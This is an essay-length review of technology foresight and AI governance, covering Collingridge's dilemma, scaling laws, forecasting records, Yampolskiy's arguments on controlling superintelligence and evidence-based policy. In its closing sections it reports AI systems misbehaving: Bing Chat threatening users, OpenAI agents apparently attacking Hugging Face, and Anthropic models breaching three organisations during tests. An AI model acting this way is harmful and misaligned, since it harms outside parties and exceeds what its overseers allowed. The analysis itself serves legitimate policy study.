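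Van de Poel's conditions require the consent of the people affected, which Collingridge's criteria do not. A power company could meet Collingridge's criteria by experimenting on a poor town in small, reversible steps without asking anyone who lived there. But the right to withdraw is hard to apply to technologies that affect everyone, such as those that alter the atmosphere, because nobody can avoid their effects. Van de Poel partly allows for this by also requiring approval from democratically legitimate bodies, though it is unclear which bodies those would be for a global technology.

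### How far ahead should ethicists look?

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that much of this work looks too far ahead. In 2007 he criticised ethicists of nanotechnology for starting with "if people could do this, we would face that problem" and soon writing as if people could already do it and the problem were urgent. He called this foreshortening the conditional. His main worry was that ethicists spend their limited time on imaginary brain implants when they could be examining real products.

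Jonas wanted people to make an effort to imagine remote dangers, while Nordmann wanted ethicists to resist doing so. Which advice is better depends partly on the stakes. If a danger is minor, speculating about it probably wastes time. De Jong accepts that a very large potential harm may deserve attention even when it is unlikely, provided the expectation behind it is realistic. This requirement resembles Gardiner's fourth condition and leaves the same difficulty of deciding what is realistic.

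De Jong proposes to match the ethical questions to the technology's stage of development. Engineers often use a nine-point scale of technology readiness, which runs from basic research to a product on the market. De Jong adds three levels of "ethics readiness":

- At points 1–3, ethicists should mainly study the promises and assumptions of the people developing the technology, which already exist and need no forecast.
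- At points 4–6, they can begin to assess likely consequences as well.
- At points 7–9, they should concentrate on consequences.

She applies this to quantum technologies. She estimates that quantum computing is at an early stage, while quantum sensors are already in use or close to it. Yet ethicists have written mostly about the consequences of quantum computers and rather little about the sensors, which supports Nordmann's complaint.

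The scheme is less convincing as a solution to Collingridge's dilemma. By the time a technology reaches point 7, its developers have made most of the important design choices, so detailed study of consequences becomes appropriate just as change becomes expensive. People can also remain ignorant of a mature technology's worst effect, as they did with CFC refrigerators for more than forty years.

### Experiments on technologies that do not exist

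Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, want to replace some of the speculation with experiments. Researchers would simulate a future technology, assign people at random to different versions of it, and measure how they behave. The simulation may be a written description, a mock phone app or virtual reality. In one study, people took orders from a robot that experimenters secretly controlled from another room.

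Their main example is their own work on driverless cars, which they began publishing in 2016. They asked people whom a car should spare if it could not avoid an accident. People generally wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy one that would protect its passengers. In a later online experiment, people around the world made more than 40 million choices about whom a car should spare.

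Rahwan and colleagues give three reasons why such results may not hold in the future. People today may fail to imagine how they would behave, the real technology may differ from the simulated one, and society may change in the meantime. About twenty years ago, for example, researchers asked the public about using nanotechnology to improve the mind, but nanotechnology didn't develop that way. Rahwan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to study technologies that have at least a working small-scale prototype, and effects that are moderate and appear quickly. This advice is sensible, but it leaves out the most disruptive technologies and slow harms such as cancer, for which foresight would be most valuable.

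Their driverless-car studies also show how researchers may choose a vivid question over an ordinary one. When driverless taxis began operating in San Francisco, city officials complained mostly about cars that stopped in the road and blocked buses and fire engines, a problem that an experiment on moral choices in unavoidable crashes could not have revealed.

Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology*, suggest a "Quantum Risk Simulator", software that would show officials a range of probabilities for each risk and update them as evidence arrived. They offer it only as a concept, and warn that relying on it too much could give a false sense of security. Such software might help with outcomes already listed, but it can't assign a probability to a harm nobody has thought of.

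### Have these methods changed any outcomes?

The clearest case for responsible innovation is a British experiment in climate engineering. In 2011 scientists planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up, to test equipment that might one day spread sunlight-reflecting particles. The research council funding the project required them to pass a review based on responsible innovation, then postponed the test to allow wider consultation. The scientists cancelled it in 2012. The review clearly delayed the test, but the scientists also had other reasons to cancel it, including a dispute over a patent application and the lack of rules for climate engineering.

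Rahwan and colleagues say that research on driverless cars has informed policy recommendations and legislation, but they concede that such influence is hard to assess because companies and sometimes governments do not disclose how they use behavioural research. Bonnefon also chaired a European Commission expert group on the ethics of driverless vehicles, which gave the research an unusually direct route into policy. This influence does not show that the resulting rules have made anyone safer. De Jong's scheme is too new to have a track record, and its first application was tentative.

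Precaution has had more success, though mostly against harms that scientists had already identified. In 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production before scientists had fully explained the ozone hole, and the treaty explicitly mentions precautionary measures. According to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, five of the histories in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume illustrate the benefits of responding quickly to early warnings. These are selected cases, so they show that early action can work but not how often it does.

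The response to quantum computers is a rare case of people acting before a technology could do harm. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor worked out how a large quantum computer could break widely used encryption. Thirty years later, before anyone had built such a machine, the American standards agency published replacement methods designed to resist it. People could foresee the harm because Shor had described exactly how it would happen, which no survey or scenario could have done. Officials also had a reason to act before the first machine was built, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have one.

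## Can the abilities and effects of AI systems be foreseen?

Shor could describe how a quantum computer would break encryption because he knew which calculation it would perform. Developers of modern AI systems rarely know this much about their products. They train a system by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on a huge set of examples, rather than by writing out the rules it follows. They then run tests to find out what it has learned.

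Predicting an AI system's performance can mean predicting its average error, its score on a particular test, or whether it will have some ability that nobody has tested for. How people will use the system, what effects it will have and how values will change are further questions, as they are for any technology.

### Dreyfus on what computers can't do

Hubert Dreyfus tried to answer such questions from a theory of human intelligence. Ihde says RAND hired him because AI programs were improving more slowly than their supporters had predicted. In 1957, for example, Herbert Simon had forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus's argument runs roughly as follows:

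1. People act intelligently mainly through bodily skill and a sense of what matters in a situation, not by following explicit rules.
2. The AI programs of the time followed explicit rules.
3. Nobody can write down enough rules to replace that skill.
4. Therefore such programs will not match human intelligence.

Dreyfus was right that these programs would disappoint their supporters. No computer had become chess champion by Simon's deadline. But in 1997 Deep Blue, which Ihde cites against Dreyfus, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus maintained that his remarks about chess described only the programs of the 1960s.

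Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, which no person can do. So even a correct account of how people play chess does not settle whether a machine can win by other means. Step 2 also fails for today's language models, which learn from examples. These models are fluent without having a body, which is evidence against the view that using language well requires one, but weaker evidence about physical skills.

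### Scaling laws

Many recent forecasters rely on measured trends instead. A language model is a program that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts, and is lower when the model gives the correct next word a higher probability. If that probability is 10%, the loss for the word is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3.

A scaling law relates average loss *L* to the computing power *C* that developers use in training:

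*L* = *aC*⁻ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* are constants. The equation has the same form as Wright's law for costs. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. A loss of 2.3 would fall to about 2.05, which is equivalent to raising the probability of the correct word from 10% to about 13%. Developers must increase the size of the model and the amount of data along with the computing power, or whichever they neglect will limit the improvement.

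In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) accept that a model's loss is highly predictable, but argue that it doesn't reveal what matters most for safety, which is how the model performs on specific tasks. Each task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change suddenly while the average improves smoothly. They compare this to weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

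OpenAI built the language model GPT-3 in several sizes, and its ability to add three-digit numbers rose sharply in the larger versions. Versions with fewer than 6 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, gave the correct answer less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, was correct 80% of the time. Someone who had tested only the small versions might have concluded that GPT-3 could not learn arithmetic.

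People may also overlook an ability that a model already has. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any subject. Ihde's point about multistability applies strongly here, because the game's purpose did little to limit what the model could do.

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, add that predictable loss makes it less risky for developers to invest in a larger model, but unpredictable abilities make it harder for them to know what will happen when people use it.

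### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Later in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues identified many tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, on which small models did no better than chance but performance rose suddenly in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might come from the way researchers scored the answers.

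Three-digit addition shows how this could happen. Suppose the answer has four digits, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁴. If *p* rises from 32% to 53% and then to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 1% to 8% and then to 80%, much as it did for GPT-3. A researcher who scored each digit separately would have seen steady improvement well before the model could add.

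Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly also depends on how many models are tested. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that with only five models of very different sizes, a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump. With many more models, the study found smooth curves on four tasks that Wei's group had called emergent. It also accurately predicted the scores of more capable models from the results of models that still did badly.

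Researchers had not fully settled the matter by 2026. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports results that fit a sudden transition, but from too few models to draw a firm conclusion. A survey from October, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still introduces emergent abilities as one of the most interesting results of scaling, then describes Schaeffer's objection.

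Schaeffer's explanation probably accounts for many of the famous cases, but the practical problem remains. Someone using a model to add up a bill needs the whole answer to be right, and a model that can carry out nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may do little damage until it learns the tenth. Forecasters can watch for this only if they have already chosen the task and found a way to measure partial success. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly holds that scores on familiar tests often improve predictably, while new kinds of ability appear in "subtle and surprising ways". Measurement can therefore turn some uncertainty about AI into risk, but it helps less with ignorance.

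### How recent forecasts fared

Forecasters have made many precise predictions about AI, so they are easier to score than Kahn and Wiener were. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted where various measures would stand at the end of 2025. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
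| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who called computers or technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

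The forecasts of test scores were mostly good. The revenue forecast was too low, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But someone who started from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only $19.2 billion.

These forecasters were volunteers, mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A panel of established experts made a worse forecast on one benchmark. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked them to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that their median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

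That error is smaller than it looks. According to a note beneath FRI's post, there were only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had as a group. The problems also change over time, and a later set may be harder. Still, FRI had previously found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests.

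Forecasts that cover more than test scores have a weaker record. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions, most of them for the following year. It rated 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. The share rated fully correct, 48%, is close to Albright's figure for forecasts made three decades ahead, although the two sets of predictions may not have been equally hard.

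### A scenario that was too fast and a model that was too slow

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), the scenario's main writers, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. For instance, they had expected a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, had grown slightly faster than they predicted.

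The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of them were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead. In July they added that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%.

In November 2026, the group concluded that it had been too cautious about one important quantity. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI systems, had investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports METR's main result, that the test scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

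Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, that outcome had a chance of under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. They now expect a system that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

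The new estimate is compatible with the earlier grading, because the 65% covered many quantities in 2025 and the five-month lead concerns only how much AI speeds up AI research. But it does show how quickly events can depart from a carefully built model's forecast. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much."

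A small change in a growth rate can also move a forecast date a long way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double, from 5.5 months to 4. If a milestone requires tasks 100 times longer than today's, that change alone brings it forward from about 37 months away to about 27. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He advises people to prepare for both early and late arrival.

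### What the tests cannot measure

The doubling times come from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Researchers can estimate the horizon only if the model fails enough of the tasks. If it completes nearly all of them, they learn only that its horizon is longer than most of the tasks.

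Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to prepare. Having three people attempt each of ten 160-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours of paid, skilled work, which is more than two years for one person. A better model may also make the tasks too easy before they are ready.

Even an accurate time horizon may not be enough to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear how long the horizon would have to be before this happened. They doubt that any finite length would necessarily be enough, since a model might do well on long, tidy test problems and still be poor at other parts of the job.

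Researchers can instead ask workers how much AI helps them. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's progress had only about doubled in speed. Part of the gap may come from steps that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for computing power, and part from exaggeration. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now out of date, but the experiment is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

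### Jobs for young workers

A good forecast of test scores is little help in predicting AI's effect on employment, even though governments collect far better data on jobs than on most social effects. FRI asked its panel what share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies would have a year's experience or less. The share was 15% in 2019 and 2023 but had since fallen to about 7%. The median expert expected it to stay near 7% until 2040, while superforecasters expected it to recover to 10%.

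Some panelists blamed AI for the low share, and others blamed the wider economy. Companies may have hired fewer beginners because AI could do the work, because interest rates had risen, or because they had hired too many people during the pandemic. It will be possible to check the forecast in a few years, but even a correct forecast would not show which explanation was right.

Economists disagree about how much AI has already affected workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread job losses. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who studied Danish workers in 2025, found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in any of eleven exposed occupations.

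Both studies could be right. The first examined whether young Americans had jobs, while the second covered Danish workers of all ages and mainly those already employed. Companies may find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to cut the pay of experienced staff. The Danish results also come from an earlier period, when the tools were weaker. A forecaster would have needed to know both how good the models would become and how employers in each country would respond to predict the effect on young workers.

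### Yampolskiy on prediction and control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that prediction and control will both fail once AI surpasses human intelligence. His case against prediction is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could predict every decision of a system more intelligent than she is.
2. She could then make all the same decisions herself.
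3. She would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts step 1.
4. So nobody can predict every decision of a more intelligent system.

This argument resembles Popper's and MacIntyre's and has a similar limit. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves but can predict that the champion will beat her. Yampolskiy accepts that people may foresee where a system is heading without foreseeing each step. However, they need to know the system's goal, and someone who is wrong about the goal may be confidently wrong about the result.

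In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) places the burden of proof on those who say highly capable AI can be controlled, and observes that nobody has shown this is possible, even in principle. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, because people may get only one chance to control it. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that this is not good enough when human survival is at stake.

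Nobody has proved that people can control such a system, but control may still be possible. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone might think of, so a single working design would refute it. Nor has anyone proved that an airline or a reactor is completely safe. Yampolskiy can answer that a crashed airliner leaves people alive to correct the mistake. That is a strong reason for caution about superintelligence, just as Jonas's rule is strongest where errors are permanent. But that argument depends on how likely failure is, and nobody can infer from the lack of a guarantee whether the chance is one in two or one in a billion.

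### What undecidability rules out

Computer science does contain a real proof of impossibility. In 1936 Turing showed that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same kind of reasoning to harm. A simplified version runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a checker that reads any program and always answers correctly whether it will do harm.
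2. Someone writes a program that contains the checker and uses it on the program's own text.
3. If the checker answers "harmful", the program stops without doing anything. If it answers "harmless", the program does harm.
4. Either answer is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. It applies to AI, but equally to web browsers and banking software, which people use successfully. Engineers usually need to know about one program, and they can choose one that is easy to check. Yampolskiy's example is a program that plays noughts and crosses. The players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can go through all of them.

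A checker can be useful even if it sometimes answers "don't know". A regulator could approve only the programs proven safe and refuse the rest, including some harmless ones. The program in step 2 would then stay off the market. This is a form of precaution, and it works well for small programs with a precise specification.

Formal verification is much harder to apply to a large language model. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers everything a model might write, and whether a paragraph about chemistry does harm depends on who reads it. Checking every case is also infeasible, because just 300 binary digits can form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a model contains many billions of digits.

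Developers therefore rely mostly on testing, which gives evidence but not proof. If a model passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail up to 30,000 times daily. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble users' requests, and the players of AI Dungeon showed how easily those can differ from what developers expect.

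Restrictions can work even if nobody can predict what the program will do. A program that has no connection to a bank can't transfer money, whatever it has learned. The automatic pause that limited the Flash Crash was a restriction of this kind. But people want AI systems that can send messages, run code and make purchases, so each restriction takes away something useful. A restriction may also fail if a system finds a flaw in it, which becomes more likely as systems get better at finding flaws in software.

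## Does the governance of AI face the same dilemma?

Governments have to decide when to regulate AI even though its developers cannot fully predict or test what their systems will do. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments agreed to support a shared summary of the evidence. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who worked on its first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). The report describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared, or a sudden improvement in AI may make the harm impossible to prevent.

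The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. A bad rule can become hard to change for much the same reasons as a bad technology, since companies hire staff to comply with it and officials build procedures around it.

### The two dilemmas compared

The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma of control, but the premises differ.

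| | Dilemma of control | Evidence dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Why early action is difficult** | Nobody knows which changes the technology needs | Evidence of the risk exists, but it is weak |
| **How people learn more** | They see what happens when many people use the technology | They also test systems before release |
| **What changes while they wait** | More people and industries depend on the technology | The technology itself improves quickly |
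| **Why late action is difficult** | Change has become slow and expensive | The harm may already have happened |

The first premise of the evidence dilemma is weaker than Collingridge's. Officials can only wait for evidence of a risk that somebody has thought of, so the evidence dilemma is about uncertainty. Collingridge's dilemma also covers ignorance, where nobody has thought of the risk at all. In 1930, for example, nobody suspected that refrigerators could damage the ozone layer.

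The last premise can hold without entrenchment. If only a company's own staff use a new AI system, the company could withdraw it without disturbing anyone else. But if the system does serious harm before the company notices, withdrawing it comes too late to prevent that harm. So governments can be too late to control AI even when nobody depends on it yet.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date because the technology improves so quickly. Bengio's 2025 edition was completed on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, which Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note saying that AI had improved since the experts assessed its risks. Collingridge didn't face this problem with cars, because a study of the exhaust from last year's models still applied to most of the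 cars on the road.

### Citing Collingridge and arguing from him

Writers on AI policy often give Collingridge's dilemma only a sentence or two. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as background to a tool for comparing policies. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) mentions it while reviewing a book on global AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the dilemma may be more apparent in AI than anywhere else, but its survey of 29 European experts does not test this. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) presents the dilemma as one cause of the pacing problem, although each problem can arise without the other.

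Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, objects that Collingridge identified a problem of timing without explaining why the knowledge is missing. Gogoll thinks someone in a software company often has the relevant knowledge early, but it doesn't reach the person making the decision. For example, a developer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but see this only as a technical compromise. A manager who would recognise it as a threat to privacy may never hear about it. If the developer does raise the issue, colleagues may discount her opinion because ethics is not her job.

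If Gogoll is right, companies could reduce some of the early ignorance about a technology without waiting for it to be widely used. Gogoll's explanation works best for harms that follow from details of the design. It works less well for AI's effect on the employment of young workers, which no developer secretly knew in advance.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*. They hold that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions, so better institutions can reduce it. Their example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. It also requires member states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out a system under official supervision before selling it. Officials can stop the trial if serious problems appear.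 A sandbox should therefore reveal some harms while the system is still easy to change, much like the small trials van de Poel recommends.

However, most of their historical examples are of late control. After the drug thalidomide caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, the United States required stricter trials of new drugs. Airlines, another of their examples, became far safer over several decades as the rules tightened. These cases show that regulators can succeed after many people have died, which is a reason to doubt the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. A better example of early control is Frances Kelsey, an official at the American drug regulator, who refused to approve thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 because the manufacturer had not given her adequate evidence that it was safe.

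### Should evidence come first?

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. He said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The same month, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should require strong evidence of risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

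Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this standard can prevent people from ever meeting it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments need evidence about AI's risks to regulate it well.
2. AI companies hold much of this evidence and choose what to disclose.
3. Researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure, and harms without precedent leave no record to study.
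4. Governments can correct some of this by making companies document and disclose more, but that is itself regulation.
5. Therefore, if governments refuse to regulate until they have strong evidence, they may never get it.

Their example for step 2 is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, though one could have helped other developers.

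Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence" that it was justified. But the government's medical advisers had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. In 2024, by contrast, Newsom could fairly say that nobody had observed an AI catastrophe. The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is always unreasonable. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Readers should have known about these ties, though they don't make the argument wrong.

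The two groups disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about process, such as duties to register models and report incidents, from rules about substance, which limit what companies may build or sell. They mainly want more process rules, while Bommasani's group applied its high standard of evidence to strong commitments. His group had also called for a registry and incident reporting, but did not say what regulators should do about either. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and others argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it.

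California moved in the same direction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, starts from the evidence dilemma. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

Such rules can reveal that a model is dangerous, but they don't necessarily stop anyone from releasing it. Somebody still has to decide how much evidence justifies a prohibition, and people disagree about who should judge the evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes the community around a leading AI research conference. But according to Casper and colleagues, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at that conference in 2023, so companies would have influence there too. *Honest Brokers in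 AI Regulation* (2026) studies the evidence that people send to American regulators. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choice towards a policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the options. An official who hears mainly from advocates may have plenty of evidence and still misunderstand the risk.

### Resilience instead of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that governments can avoid much of this problem by relying less on prediction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

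1. Inventing an AI method, turning it into products and using those products in important work are separate stages.
2. The last stage is slow, because organisations, laws and habits have to change.
3. So AI will transform the economy over decades, which leaves time to respond.
4. Nobody can give a meaningful probability for an AI catastrophe, so such estimates are a poor basis for drastic policies.
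5. Governments should therefore prefer measures that limit the damage from many possible failures.

They call this approach resilience. It includes better computer security, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because such limits are hard to enforce and create single points of failure.

Resilience requires less foresight than precaution. A hospital with reliable backups can recover from an attack on its computers whether a person or an AI system carried it out. Bengio and colleagues consider resilience important because they expect other safeguards to fail sometimes.

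Step 3 is the weak point, because slow adoption gives people time only if the harm depends on adoption. An AI system can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as happened in 2026. Resilience also works only if people can recover from the damage, so it offers little protection against the permanent catastrophes that worried Jonas. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is likely to cause one, but given step 4, they can't put a probability on that either.

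### Regulation as continuous adjustment

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, thinks that laws such as the AI Act mistakenly treat an AI system's risk as the same wherever people use it. These laws place systems in categories and impose duties on each category. But a program that summarises job applications may be harmless until an employer rejects everyone with a poor summary. Companies may also respond to the categories by splitting a high-risk system into parts that each fall below the limit, or by passing the risk on to their customers.

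Paz therefore wants governments to treat each rule as an intervention in a complex system, and to watch and correct the rule's effects. Before adopting a rule, governments would map the decision-makers and their incentives, then simulate how companies might react. The simulation is meant to reveal possible side effects, not to predict exactly what will happen.

This is close to Collingridge's advice to look for mistakes and correct them, and companies do adapt to rules. But Paz gives no measurements of how much harm present rules have displaced, so the claim that they often fail is still a hypothesis. He also accepts that some developments cannot be undone, and continuous adjustment does not help with those. Adjustment gives companies a new chance to lobby each time officials revise a rule, too.

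### How entrenched is AI?

AI already has far more users than most technologies had at the same age. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Revenue has grown quickly too. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

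According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before. If these assets lasted five years, they would lose $145 billion in value each year, slightly more than the reported annual revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This calculation is rough, since some of the equipment serves businesses other than AI and buildings last longer than computer chips. But with this much invested, the companies have a strong financial reason to resist rules that would slow sales.

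Collingridge thought that dependence between technologies mattered more than money already spent, and by that measure AI is less entrenched. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Most firms could probably still give up AI more easily than a suburban family in 1980 could have given up its car.

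How hard AI is to change also depends on which part of it people want to change. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly, and customers can switch to another. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download their trained parameters, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall these models after release. Withdrawing a model also leaves in place the data centres and working habits that support AI in general.

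### Learning late in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that it had been attacked. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents was likely responsible. Later that month Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

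These delays are far shorter than the 45 years it took to discover what CFCs do to the ozone layer. Researchers had also warned for years that AI agents might escape human control, and the 2025 edition of Bengio's report noted modest progress in abilities that could allow this. The developers knew that something like this could happen, but not that it was happening. In this respect, AI fits the evidence dilemma better than it fits Collingridge's.

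Even short delays matter when a system can act quickly, and Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew the cause. That gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because Hugging Face's monitoring worked when OpenAI's had not. The attack also counts against relying on slow adoption, since these agents did not need millions of customers to cause harm.

### Acting late in 2026

The developers then showed they could still stop some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

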